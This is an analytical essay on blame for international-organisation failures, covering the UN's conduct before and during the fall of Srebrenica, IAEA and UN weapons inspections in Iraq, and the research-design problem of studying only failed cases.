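On 16 April 1993, with Serb forces about to enter Srebrenica, the Council demanded in resolution 819 that everyone treat the town as a "safe area" free from attack. The Council did not give UNPROFOR, the UN force in Bosnia, the troops or the authority to enforce this. After consulting Council members, the Secretariat told the force commander that the resolution created no military obligation to protect the town. UNPROFOR instead arranged a ceasefire under which the Bosniak defenders were to hand over their weapons. They gave up about 300, many of which did not work.

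In May the Council added Sarajevo, Tuzla, Žepa, Goražde and Bihać to the list. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali's representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan, had warned the members that UNPROFOR would need at least a brigade in each town and that the Secretary-General did not have the means. The force commander thought protecting such areas was a job for combat troops. On 28 May the Secretariat advised the Council that without a ceasefire the idea was "virtually impossible to implement".

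A week later the Council passed resolution 836, sponsored by France, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked UNPROFOR "to deter attacks" on the safe areas, and the drafters avoided "protect" and "defend". Peacekeepers "acting in self-defence" could respond to bombardments of the safe areas with force. This wording is hard to apply, because a shell that lands on a market bombards the safe area without attacking a peacekeeper. The Russian ambassador said UN troops would now stop any attack, while the American ambassador said her government had voted "with no illusions". Venezuela abstained, and its ambassador predicted that the safe areas would not be safe.

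The Secretariat read the resolution in two ways. In August 1993 it told UNPROFOR that it could call for air power in response to bombardments as well as in self-defence. In May 1995, Boutros-Ghali told the Council that the resolution allowed force only in self-defence. The Council had written the ambiguity into the mandate, but officials chose the narrower reading shortly before the attack on Srebrenica.

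### 34,000 troops or 7,600

Shortly after the vote, the Secretariat told the sponsors that the plan would take about 32,000 more soldiers. The British ambassador objected most strongly and preferred a "light option" of some 5,000. Boutros-Ghali then gave the Council both options in writing. The force commander wanted about 34,000 troops to deter attacks through strength, but the Council chose the lighter option, under which UNPROFOR would start with 7,600 and rely on the threat of air attack.

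At first, none of the five sponsors offered additional troops, although France and Britain later sent some to other safe areas. Seven months after the decision, fewer than 3,000 of the 7,600 troops had arrived. When the force commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to Srebrenica, the battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government. A Dutch battalion took over from the Canadians there in early 1994.

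Srebrenica is much better evidence against member states than the small force in Rwanda, because officials named a larger number of troops and governments turned it down. But the Secretariat was also partly to blame. Several Muslim countries offered large contingents, which worried officials because they did not expect the Bosnian Serbs to accept them. Requiring the attackers' consent made sense for peacekeeping, but not for a mission meant to deter those attackers. Boutros-Ghali had also told the Council that Srebrenica needed no reinforcement under the light option, so even if all 7,600 troops had arrived promptly, they might not have strengthened its garrison.

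### Two keys for one weapon

The light option depended on NATO aircraft. The UN distinguished between close air support, which meant attacks on forces firing at peacekeepers, and air strikes, which could hit more distant targets for a wider military or political purpose. In August 1993 the UN and NATO agreed that the Secretary-General would authorize the first use of air power. After that, air strikes would need the consent of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander. People called this arrangement the "dual key" because either side could stop an attack by withholding consent.

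A request for close air support from Srebrenica also had to go up the UN's own chain of command, from the battalion to Tuzla, then Sarajevo, then Zagreb, where Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative, had to approve it. French peacekeepers at Bihać made the first request under this procedure in March 1994, but no aircraft attacked because approval took too long.

At Goražde the following month, NATO aircraft bombed Serb positions on two successive days, and the shelling stopped each time. Serb forces then seized about 150 UN personnel and shot down a NATO plane. NATO's commander responded by refusing to attack individual tanks, so NATO as well as the UN withheld approval for air attacks. UNPROFOR officers concluded afterwards that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing to see whether NATO would bomb them.

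Governments were divided too. In November 1994, during a Serb attack on Bihać, the Secretariat asked the countries with troops in Bosnia whether they wanted more forceful use of air power. It offered to seek the Council's authority if they wished to overrule the commanders. Of the 17 ambassadors who spoke, nine supported UNPROFOR's restraint, including those of three permanent members, and eight could not understand why it was not doing more. They reached no decision. Officials who preferred caution could fairly claim the support of about half the governments whose soldiers were at risk.

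### The hostages of May and June 1995

By the spring of 1995 the UN's generals disagreed about how to respond to Serb attacks. Rupert Smith, the British general who commanded UNPROFOR in Sarajevo, wanted to use more force. His superior in Zagreb, the French general Bernard Janvier, feared that air attacks would draw the UN into the war and lead to hostage-taking. On 24 May Janvier proposed to the Council that UNPROFOR withdraw its battalions from the eastern enclaves, including Srebrenica, and leave only observers. Several members objected that this would put the towns in greater danger, since the UN seemed unwilling to defend them from the air.

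The next day Akashi authorized air strikes on ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb capital, after Serb forces ignored an ultimatum about heavy weapons around Sarajevo. The Serb forces responded by shelling Tuzla, where one explosion killed 71 people. After more strikes on 26 May, they took several hundred UN personnel hostage and handcuffed some of them to likely targets. Akashi instructed Smith to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of carrying out the mandate for the time being.

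France, Britain and the Netherlands then offered a rapid reaction force of two heavily armed brigades. Smith wanted it to open supply routes to the enclaves, and said he would rather not have it if his superiors would not let it fight. Akashi insisted that it follow peacekeeping rules, and even objected to its name as too confrontational. Janvier doubted that it was strong enough to hold a route open. The Secretariat agreed that the force should not enforce anything. On 19 June Akashi wrote to the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, to assure him that the new troops would not change UNPROFOR's peacekeeping character. The United States publicly protested the letter.

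The argument over this force is strong evidence for the culture explanation. Officials had cited a lack of heavy equipment as a reason for restraint, but when governments offered some of it, officials tried to limit its use before it had arrived. The force could not have saved Srebrenica, because the Bosniak-Croat Federation was restricting its deployment and it was not ready in July. But the same preference for restraint shaped decisions about air power that month.

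### Five days of requests

The Serb attack began early on 6 July. The UN's investigators could not find written records of every request for help, but they could reconstruct the main ones.

| Date | What the Dutch battalion wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Close air support for an observation post under tank fire | Tuzla approved it. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it, and officers in Zagreb apparently agreed |
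| 8 July | Close air support for the same post | Sarajevo discouraged it again and preferred to withdraw the soldiers |
| 10 July, evening | Close air support as Serb infantry neared the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved it. Janvier decided to wait until morning |
| 11 July | Massive air strikes, which it expected at dawn, and then close air support | Akashi approved close air support at 12:17. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40, after the town had fallen |

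The delay in air support on 11 July was partly due to confusion. Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers waiting for air strikes that nobody had ordered, while their superiors waited for them to report a new attack. A request for air support was then delayed by about half an hour between Srebrenica and Sarajevo, perhaps because it was on the wrong form or because the fax line had failed. The NATO aircraft, which had been in the air since six, returned to Italy to refuel.

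Accounts differ over who refused the earlier requests. McMahon (2000) reports that David Harland, who wrote the UN report, told a symposium that Janvier had turned down at least five. The report places the refusals of 6 and 8 July in Sarajevo. It is probably more reliable because it traces each request separately. Kees Nicolai, the Dutch general who discouraged those requests, said he did not think they met Janvier's criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. Janvier's policy therefore stopped requests that may never have reached him.

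The officers in Zagreb who apparently agreed with Nicolai were also Dutch. They may have been applying UN policy, protecting their compatriots, or both. The Dutch government did not forbid air attacks at first. On the evening of 10 July, Janvier had his chief of staff ask the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, for his position. Voorhoeve replied that the Netherlands would accept Janvier's decision even if the Serbs retaliated against Dutch hostages. That night Thom Karremans, the battalion's commander, told Zagreb that air support would not be useful until morning.

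Voorhoeve did intervene the following afternoon. After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees. Voorhoeve asked Akashi to call off the aircraft because Dutch troops were too close to the targets, and Akashi felt he had no choice. This is a well-documented case of a government putting its soldiers' safety first, but it cannot explain why the town fell, because Serb troops were already in it.

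The refusals of 6 and 8 July may have mattered more. Serb documents and officials indicate that the attack began with limited aims, and that commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after meeting little resistance. At a 2015 conference in The Hague, Zeid Ra'ad al Hussein, a former UN official in Bosnia, dated that decision to 9 July (transcript in *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide*). An air attack before then might have changed Serb plans, as air attacks seem to have done for a time at Goražde, but it might also have led to more hostage-taking.

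### What the Dutch battalion did

About 600 Dutch soldiers were in the enclave, about 300 of them infantry. Serb forces had cut off their fuel in February and kept about 150 others from returning from leave. The besieging troops numbered 1,000 to 2,000 and had tanks and artillery. The Dutch fired flares and shot over the attackers' heads but never directly at them. They also refused to return the weapons that Bosniak fighters had surrendered in 1993, because, as one senior officer put it, defending the enclave was UNPROFOR's job. Those weapons would probably not have changed the battle, but Annan later thought the refusal was a particularly bad decision for a force so unwilling to fight.

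When the town fell, more than 20,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, fled to the battalion's base at Potočari. The Dutch let in 4,000 to 5,000 and kept the rest outside. Nicolai told the Hague conference that UNPROFOR had meant to organize the evacuation itself, but Mladić's buses arrived first, on 12 July. Serb soldiers separated the men from the women, supposedly to look for war criminals. Karremans said he had not thought at the time that the soldiers would kill the men.

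There were signs that the Serbs would kill the men they took away. On 13 July, Dutch soldiers found nine bodies near the base, all shot in the back, and others heard shots after Serbs had led men away. The soldiers did not report everything promptly. Annan thought that fuller reports might have forced a stronger response and saved some lives. On the afternoon of 13 July, the battalion had the refugees inside the base leave too, including several hundred men.

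Most of the victims were never at the UN base in Potočari. Up to 15,000 men had set out on foot for Tuzla, many of them doubting that the UN would protect them. Muhamed Duraković, a survivor, told the conference that of the more than 8,000 people killed, the killers took about 2,000 from Potočari and about 6,000 from the woods. Braver conduct at the base might have saved some of the 2,000 but could have done little for the men in the woods.

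### Impartiality and the misreading of Serb aims

Annan's report supports much of the culture explanation. He wrote that he and other senior officials had been "deeply reluctant" to use air power because they feared seeming to enter the war, losing control once bombing began, disrupting aid, and provoking reprisals against peacekeepers. The hostage crisis showed that the danger of reprisals was real. But Annan also wrote of errors "rooted in a philosophy of impartiality and non-violence", and Boutros-Ghali had told the Council in May 1995 that the UN's aims required non-military methods, so he was defending a principle, not only complaining about a shortage of troops.

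This outlook may also have affected what officials believed was happening. On 10 July the Secretariat told the Council that Serb forces had stopped shelling the town and that Bosniaks had fired on a Dutch armoured vehicle. In fact, Serb forces were still shelling the town and had fired on the vehicle themselves. The second error began with a Dutch officer, who had corrected it by early afternoon. A Council member asked officials to check the story, but apparently nobody did. Annan thought such mistakes reflected a general tendency to assume that all sides were equally to blame. He doubted that better information would have changed the outcome, because many Council members had their own sources.

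Officials could have known what the Serbs wanted. Council members who visited Srebrenica in April 1993 wrote that its fall would probably have led to a massacre, and accused the Serbs of "a slow-motion process of genocide". Zeid told the conference that the people of Srebrenica knew what was coming, while the international staff, who had worked with all sides for three or four years, were shocked. Governments had read the same warning, so the Secretariat was not alone in this misjudgement.

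Later events favour the state-centred explanation. In late July, after a meeting of governments in London, Boutros-Ghali passed his authority over air strikes to the military commanders. At the end of August NATO began a heavy bombing campaign, which Annan credits with helping to end the war. The Secretariat's beliefs can hardly have changed in seven weeks, but governments had become more willing to fight. Individuals also mattered. Janvier was away when the UN had to approve the bombing, and Smith, who had wanted a tougher policy all along, gave the UN's approval.

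### Which secret deals are documented

Newspapers reported in June 1995 that Janvier had secured the hostages' release by promising Mladić an end to air attacks. The two generals did meet three times that month, and at their first meeting Mladić produced a written agreement linking the release to an end to the attacks. Janvier reported that he had refused to sign it. The UN's investigators found no evidence of a deal, and neither did the Dutch historians who later studied the question.

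There is better evidence of an understanding among governments. In The Observer in 2015, Florence Hartmann and Ed Vulliamy described declassified American documents from late May 1995, in which President Bill Clinton's advisers agreed to accept a pause in air strikes without announcing it. This shows that the UN's commanders were not alone in wanting to avoid another confrontation. It does not explain the refusals of 6 and 8 July, because a pause in air strikes did not rule out close air support for peacekeepers under attack.

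Some people also suspected that the Bosnian government had agreed to give up Srebrenica in exchange for land around Sarajevo. Serb leaders had proposed this exchange, which would have made a peace map easier to draw. But the UN found no sign that anyone had agreed to let the town fall. At the symposium McMahon covered, the law professor Paul Williams argued that UN officials had followed a policy of "coercive appeasement" to win Serbia's cooperation. Most of the other panellists saw no clear intent to make the town fall, though some thought there had been tacit agreement to let it fall.

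### Three accounts of who was responsible

Annan placed the primary responsibility on the Serb leaders who planned and carried out the killing. He said the Security Council, other governments, the Secretariat and the mission in Bosnia were among those who failed to stop them. He thought that creating safe areas without the warring parties' consent or a credible deterrent was a more fundamental mistake than any error by the troops. He could not determine what governments' intelligence services had known, because the UN depended on those governments for that information.

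The Dutch government asked NIOD, the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation, to investigate. *Srebrenica: A 'Safe' Area*, published in April 2002, concluded that the government had sent lightly armed soldiers on a badly conceived and almost impossible mission, partly from humanitarian feeling and partly to raise the country's standing. The report largely excused the battalion for failing to stop the attack, but criticized the army's leaders for keeping information from the minister. Prime Minister Wim Kok's government resigned within a week of its publication.

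The two investigations are compatible. Annan's focused on decisions made in New York, Zagreb and Sarajevo, while NIOD's examined why the Netherlands had volunteered. Each was unusually critical of the institution that had ordered it, which makes its criticisms more credible. NIOD's focus on the Dutch is not evidence that their government did more damage than the five sponsors that at first sent nobody.

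The 2015 conference reached no joint verdict. In its report on the meeting, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) describes "sharp disconnects" between policymakers in New York, peacekeepers in Bosnia and the people they were supposed to protect. Karremans recalled asking for someone more senior to negotiate with Mladić and getting no answer. Shashi Tharoor, who had led the Secretariat's team on the former Yugoslavia, objected when an American participant called Srebrenica proof that UN peacekeeping was bankrupt. He replied that peacekeeping had been the wrong tool and that "we pointed this out repeatedly to the Security Council".

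The documents support Tharoor. The Secretariat raised doubts before resolution 836, gave the sponsors a realistic estimate of the troops needed after it passed, and kept warning that the safe areas did not work. Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to revise the policy in May 1994 and again a year later, but its divided members did not respond. The Council bears most of the blame for keeping the mandate, because a secretariat cannot rewrite its own.

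His defence is weaker on what officials recommended. In March 1994 Boutros-Ghali advised the Council against shrinking the mandate to match its resources, because "soldiering on in hope" seemed better than withdrawing. Officials also cited Srebrenica as a relative success. They did tell the Council that its policy was failing, but by 1995 their preferred solution to the gap between promise and means was to abandon any commitment to deter attacks by force.

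Twenty years after the massacre, UN officials still stressed different causes. UN News' *UN officials recall 'horror' of Srebrenica* (2015) covers a Council meeting on the anniversary, where Jan Eliasson, the Deputy Secretary-General, said peacekeepers still faced "paralyzing divisions among Member States", as they had in Srebrenica. Zeid, by then the UN's human rights chief, spoke of the organization's own "hesitation" and "timidity".

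### What the courts decided

Victims' families sued both the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts. The association Mothers of Srebrenica lost its case against the UN because the UN has immunity from national courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision in 2013, even though the families had no other court where they could sue the UN.

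The cases against the Netherlands depended on whether the battalion's actions could be attributed to the Dutch state. The government argued that Dutch soldiers under UN command acted only for the UN. The courts instead applied the International Law Commission's test of "effective control", under which the formal chain of command was not decisive. On the evening of 11 July, senior Dutch officers met Janvier in Zagreb and helped decide that the battalion and the refugees should leave. The courts held that from about 11 p.m. the Dutch state had effective control over how the battalion treated the refugees in its base.

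The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica let Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter for the UN's military observers, stay in its base but sent his family out, and Serb forces killed them. Nuhanović sued the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for the deaths of his father, his brother and Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who had worked for the battalion. The court added that the Netherlands could be liable even if the UN was also responsible for the same acts.

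Mothers of Srebrenica won a narrower victory for about 350 other men whom the battalion had sent out of the base. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Dutch should have given them the choice of staying. It put the chance that the Serbs would then have left them alone at 10 percent, and made the state liable for 10 percent of the families' losses. An appeal court had earlier estimated the chance at 30 percent.

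The 10 percent in the ruling is the estimated chance that 350 men would have survived if one decision, taken two days after the town fell, had gone differently. That comes to 35 expected lives, less than half of one percent of the dead. Press reports often misread the ruling and described the Netherlands as "10 percent responsible" for Srebrenica, but neither percentage measures the country's contribution to the massacre.

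No court assessed how many people might have lived if the sponsors of resolution 836 had sent 34,000 troops, or if Janvier had called in aircraft on 10 July. The courts attributed the battalion's conduct before the evening of 11 July to the UN, which has immunity. By the same rule, Nicolai's refusals also count as UN conduct, although he was a Dutch general refusing a Dutch battalion's requests.

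## Weapons inspection in Iraq: what inspectors missed and what governments overrode

In Rwanda and Bosnia, officials and governments failed in the same operations, so it is hard to say what either would have achieved if the other had done better. Their failures are easier to separate in weapons inspection in Iraq, because they happened at different times. Before 1991, inspectors missed a large secret nuclear programme. In 2003, inspectors reported finding no hidden stocks of banned weapons. The United States led an invasion anyway, and it turned out that there were no such stocks.

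### A broad duty and narrow procedures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs a system of checks, known as safeguards, to verify that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its secretariat employs the inspectors, and its governing body is a Board of Governors from 35 member states. Hans Blix led the secretariat as Director General when the Iraqi programme came to light.

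Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. To put this into practice, governments negotiated a model agreement, which the Board approved in April 1971. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) shows that the agreement's procedures were much narrower than its purpose. Its opening paragraphs covered all nuclear material in a country, but on routine visits inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside facilities the state had declared. A state could build a new plant without telling the agency until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

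The agreement let the agency get around these limits by requesting a special inspection elsewhere if it thought its information inadequate. If the state refused, the Board could insist and report continued refusal to the Security Council. By 1991, the agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

Iraq had declared two reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, Security Council resolution 687 let inspectors go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had been separating plutonium and enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, some of them next door to those the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting. Elsewhere, they found two more enrichment plants, a centrifuge factory, and a plant for making nuclear weapons.

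Iraq had broken its agreement, but it had also exploited gaps in it. Some of the largest plants were still under construction, so Iraq did not yet have to report them. It also did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate it had produced at home, because the material was not yet pure enough. Other violations took place inside safeguarded facilities. According to the IAEA's record of its 1991 General Conference, Australia's delegate said that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium there.

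### Did inspectors stop looking, or did states stop them?

In *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, the arms control scholar Trevor Findlay (2021) argues that bureaucratic culture was to blame. He says staff came to assume that no state would run a secret programme alongside its declared one, and that their job was to account for declared material. Many inspectors were engineers, who found it more satisfying to measure what was in front of them than to speculate about what might be missing. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the agency in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office thought safeguards applied only to declared material.

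This assumption was not in the treaty. *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Findlay, Pursuit, 2022) recounts that during the original negotiations, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. Other governments rejected the idea because a state could cheat by leaving things out of its declaration, but inspectors ended up working largely as South Africa had wanted.

But governments had encouraged the habit. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the agency's safeguards department, recalled that the 1970 negotiations had made looking for clandestine activities "out of the question", almost a taboo. This fits with South Africa's defeat if governments rejected a written limit but still made clear that they did not want inspectors to search. People outside the agency also shared the habit. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once told his boss he did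 not see why inspectors checked only declared material, since nobody would divert that. His boss tapped him on the head and said he would eventually understand.

Some lawyers doubt that there was any drift. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) disputes her argument that the standard agreement always allowed the agency to investigate undeclared material. It objects that her evidence comes mainly from Board resolutions passed in the years just after the Gulf War, when the discovery in Iraq had shocked the Board's members. Those resolutions are better evidence of what governments wanted after Iraq than of what they had agreed to in 1971. If the objection is right, inspectors who checked only declared material were following the rules.

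Governments also kept intelligence from the agency. Before the war, at least one member state suspected the site at Tarmiya, where Iraq was building an enrichment plant, and others were intercepting Iraq's secret orders for centrifuge equipment. Blix told a US Senate committee that the agency had not used special inspections mainly because nothing had indicated a need for them (Blix 1991, *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*). That explanation is too generous to the agency, since Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the press had reported nuclear smuggling, and Saddam Hussein had spoken publicly of his nuclear ambitions. However, the agency's rules barred inspectors from using press reports in their assessments.

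Blix also blamed the agency's budget, which had not grown in real terms for seven years. The agency had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations and visited research reactors only twice a year. He thought more frequent visits might have deterred Iraq, but they would have done less to uncover the programme if inspectors had kept returning to the same agreed points.

### Two tests of the rival readings

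The inspections that followed in Iraq support the case against member states. Resolution 687 gave the agency new rights in April 1991, and within months its own inspectors and laboratories had exposed much of the programme. Member states told the first team to look at Tarmiya and directed the sixth to documents on the weapons programme. The agency now had better access and intelligence, while staff habits could hardly have changed so fast. The comparison is imperfect because everyone now had reason to distrust Iraq. Blix also gave the operation to a special team under Maurizio Zifferero, who ran the research department rather than the safeguards department, according to the IAEA's account.

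In North Korea a year later, by contrast, the agency was working under the old standard agreement. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but analysis of particles that inspectors wiped from surfaces in its plutonium plant showed that it had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite images of two suspected waste stores, and Blix requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused, the Board declared it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

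The old rules had therefore allowed much more than the agency had tried in Iraq, which supports the culture explanation. But the agency never got into the waste stores, and its case for a special inspection depended partly on American intelligence. The two cases suggest that habit kept anyone from pressing Iraq for wider access, but that pressing might not have been enough because the agency had weak rights and governments withheld intelligence. Inspectors deserve more of the blame for Tuwaitha, where they were already on site and could at least have asked about the other buildings, while governments deserve more for the distant plants, which the agency had little chance of finding without a tip.

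### Who had to agree to the reforms

The agency could change some practices under its existing agreements, although it still sought the Board's support. Other changes needed each state's consent.

| Change | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared sites | The Board | It reaffirmed the existing right in February 1992 but expected the agency to use it only on "rare occasions" |
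| Earlier notice of new plants | The Board, then each state in its detailed arrangements | The Board called for notice as soon as a state decided to build |
| Use of intelligence | The Board, plus any state willing to share it | The Board did not mention it in its 1992 decision but accepted American satellite images of North Korea in 1993 |
| Environmental sampling | The Board | It accepted sampling in 1995 wherever inspectors already had access, and more widely in 1997 |
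| Additional Protocol | A committee open to all members, the Board, then each state | The Board approved the model in May 1997, but it binds only states that adopt it |

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the agency information on a state's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. Under it, inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site and can ask to go elsewhere to resolve a question. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted it. Iran, Egypt and Brazil were among those that had not adopted it.

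As Rosenthal and colleagues describe, many governments wanted a stronger agency but worried about the consequences for themselves. Germany feared the agency would look like an "international police force" and changed its position only after President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might face inspection. Developing countries feared losing technical assistance. The secretariat dropped a proposal that states report on commercial and military sites near their nuclear facilities.

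To reassure Brazil and others, the secretariat said in 1995 that it did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers' premises. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this with earlier assurances about special inspections, and warn that lax practice could return. If officials promise not to use a power, using it may soon seem too provocative. Findlay thinks the agency's culture has improved a great deal, and says staff are now expected to ask whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. But he adds that nobody has surveyed the staff thoroughly enough to know what they really assume.

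### Inspectors who would not take sides

The Security Council also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, describes how stubborn UNSCOM could be with powerful governments. It set up an intelligence unit despite American objections and later, despite Russian objections, a unit to investigate concealment. When France and Russia complained in 1998 that its inspectors were too aggressive, UNSCOM refused to ease off without an order from the whole Council.

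UNSCOM was less successful at keeping out spies. In 1998 and 1999, credible evidence emerged that American intelligence officers had joined its inspections and planted listening devices. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq did not let them back. For the next four years the IAEA could do little more than check some sealed uranium once a year, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

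In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix came out of retirement to lead. Its staff worked under the UN's ordinary civil service rules, and it had no deputy's post that went by custom to an American.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. The US government wanted the Council to authorize war and hoped that UNMOVIC or the IAEA, by then under Mohamed ElBaradei, would declare Iraq in serious breach of its obligations. Neither did. Both reported that substantial stocks of weapons from Iraq's earlier programmes had been destroyed and that new inspections had found no hidden ones, but they declined to certify that Iraq had fully complied.

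Some senior American officials concluded that Blix was a liar. The United States and Britain argued that resolution 687 already allowed them to enforce its terms, while France and Russia held that war required a new resolution. The Council never passed one, and the invasion began in March 2003.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country. It had thousands of staff and unrestricted access, and spent more in one year than UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq inspections had spent in twelve years. It found no evidence that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction at the time of the invasion.

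### Tierney's "delegation success and policy failure"

Tierney argues that critics misidentified the principal and so called the inspectors bad agents. The inspectors answered to the Security Council as a whole, so complaints from Washington, Paris or Moscow did not bind them, and any permanent member could veto a change to their orders. On this view, the inspectors did what the Council had asked, and the failure came when its members could not agree on what to do with the results.

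Tierney's evidence suggests that pressure from Council members, which Hawkins and colleagues had stressed, rarely worked. In this case, disagreement among governments protected a secretariat that was doing its job well.

Tierney is less convincing when he treats the absence of weapons as proof that inspection had been highly effective, because sanctions, bombing and Iraq's own decisions may also have contributed to that absence. He concedes that his focus on formal authority cannot explain American spying inside UNSCOM, which no Council vote had authorized. The spying is a clear case of a member state damaging an organization from within.

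The inspectors' caution in 2003 also had a drawback. If they had declared that Iraq had complied, the case for war would have been harder to sustain, and they would have been right about the weapons. But nobody can prove that a country has hidden nothing, and the inspectors had good reason to avoid guessing because the IAEA had already trusted Iraq too much once.

Even a firmer report might not have prevented the war. The US Congress had called for regime change in Iraq in 1998, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had suggested that sanctions might continue indefinitely. A government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied by his disarmament. The inspectors could report to the Council, but they had no power to enforce its resolutions or restrain a permanent member.

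Their reports did increase the war's burden on the United States, by making it harder to win a resolution and get allies to share that burden. Early 2003 polls that Tierney cites show how much a resolution could have raised support for the war in allied countries. In Canada, support was 10 percent without UN approval and 56 percent with it. In Germany, it was 9 percent without approval and 48 percent with it.

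Better inspectors might have uncovered part of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, but it is hard to see how they could have stopped the 2003 invasion. Wider inspection rights would not have been enough in the 1980s unless staff had been willing to use them. Inspectors in both periods reported that they had found nothing seriously wrong, but the 2003 finding deserved much more trust because inspectors had been free to look for what Iraq had not declared, and had done so.

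## What studying only failures can and cannot show

Scholars chose most of the cases in the debate over blame because something had gone terribly wrong. This selection on failures makes it hard to tell causes of failure from traits that organizations share whether or not they fail. The Iraq inspectors of 2003 are an unusual case because they did their job well.

King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook on research design, give a rule against studying only cases with the same outcome, such as failures. A scholar who wants to explain why wars break out, for example, cannot look only at wars.

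### Forty invented missions

Suppose the UN has run 40 missions and 10 failed. A researcher studies the 10 failures and finds that in eight of them the staff had a rigid rule culture, meaning they followed procedure even when it harmed the mission. This finding alone can't show that the culture made failure more likely, because the culture may have been just as common in the successful missions. If 24 of the 30 successful missions also had it, the rate would be 80% in both groups.

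| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rigid rule culture** | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| **No rigid rule culture** | 2 | 6 | 25% |

A quarter of the missions with a rigid culture failed, and so did a quarter of those without one. The culture was present in 80 percent of the failures only because it was present in 80 percent of all missions.

The researcher could have found the same 10 failures whether missions with a rigid culture failed more often or less often than the others. If only six of the successful missions had a rigid culture, 57 percent of the rigid missions would have failed, compared with 8 percent of the others, and there would be good reason to suspect the culture. If 29 of the successes had it, 22 percent of the rigid missions would have failed, compared with 67 percent of the others, and rigid rules would seem to protect missions. A trait goes with a higher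 risk of failure only if it is more common among failures than among successes, and nobody can work that out from the failures alone.

Even the full table would not prove what caused the failures, because headquarters might impose stricter rules on the most dangerous missions, which would fail more often under any rules.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from research on economic growth. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth in East Asia,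 but 7 percent in a much wider sample of developing countries, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. But the published version of the paper retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

King and colleagues also describe a similar problem in research on military deterrence. Scholars often studied acute crises, in which earlier threats had already failed to prevent a confrontation, and so missed the threats that had worked. Research on peacekeeping has the same problem, because a mission that calms a town in its first month is unlikely to lead to an inquiry or a book.

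### How the same habit can hide a real cause

Studying only failures can understate the effect of a suspected cause as well as exaggerate it. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, explain that scholars who compare only extreme cases with one another will usually underestimate the effect. In their invented data, each extra unit of the cause raised the outcome by 0.77 across all cases, but by only 0.18 among the cases with the highest outcomes.

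Comparing peacekeeping disasters only with one another will make staff seem to matter less than they do. A mission with alert, flexible staff is likely to end in disaster only if something else goes very wrong, such as governments sending almost no troops, while a mission with rigid staff can end in disaster after smaller problems. The disasters with good staff will therefore tend to be the ones with the least helpful governments.

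Scholars may blame bureaucratic culture too much if they list what Rwanda and Srebrenica had in common, or too little if they ask why one failure was worse than the other.

### Both sides started from disasters

Most of Barnett and Finnemore's examples are failures. Besides the cases from Bosnia, Lesotho and the UN's refugee agency, they cite critics of the International Monetary Fund's response to the Asian financial crises of the late 1990s. The Fund prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending. It later admitted that these policies had made matters worse. Before blaming the standard formula, one would want to know how often the Fund had used it and how often it had worked, which Barnett and Finnemore do not report.

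Their claim that UN officials hold elections out of habit has the same gap. Dorn and Collins (2020), in *Peacekeeping Works*, deny that the UN is fixated on elections and call them a key way to engage local people. If successful missions also held elections, the habit can't explain failure without another condition, such as holding elections too early.

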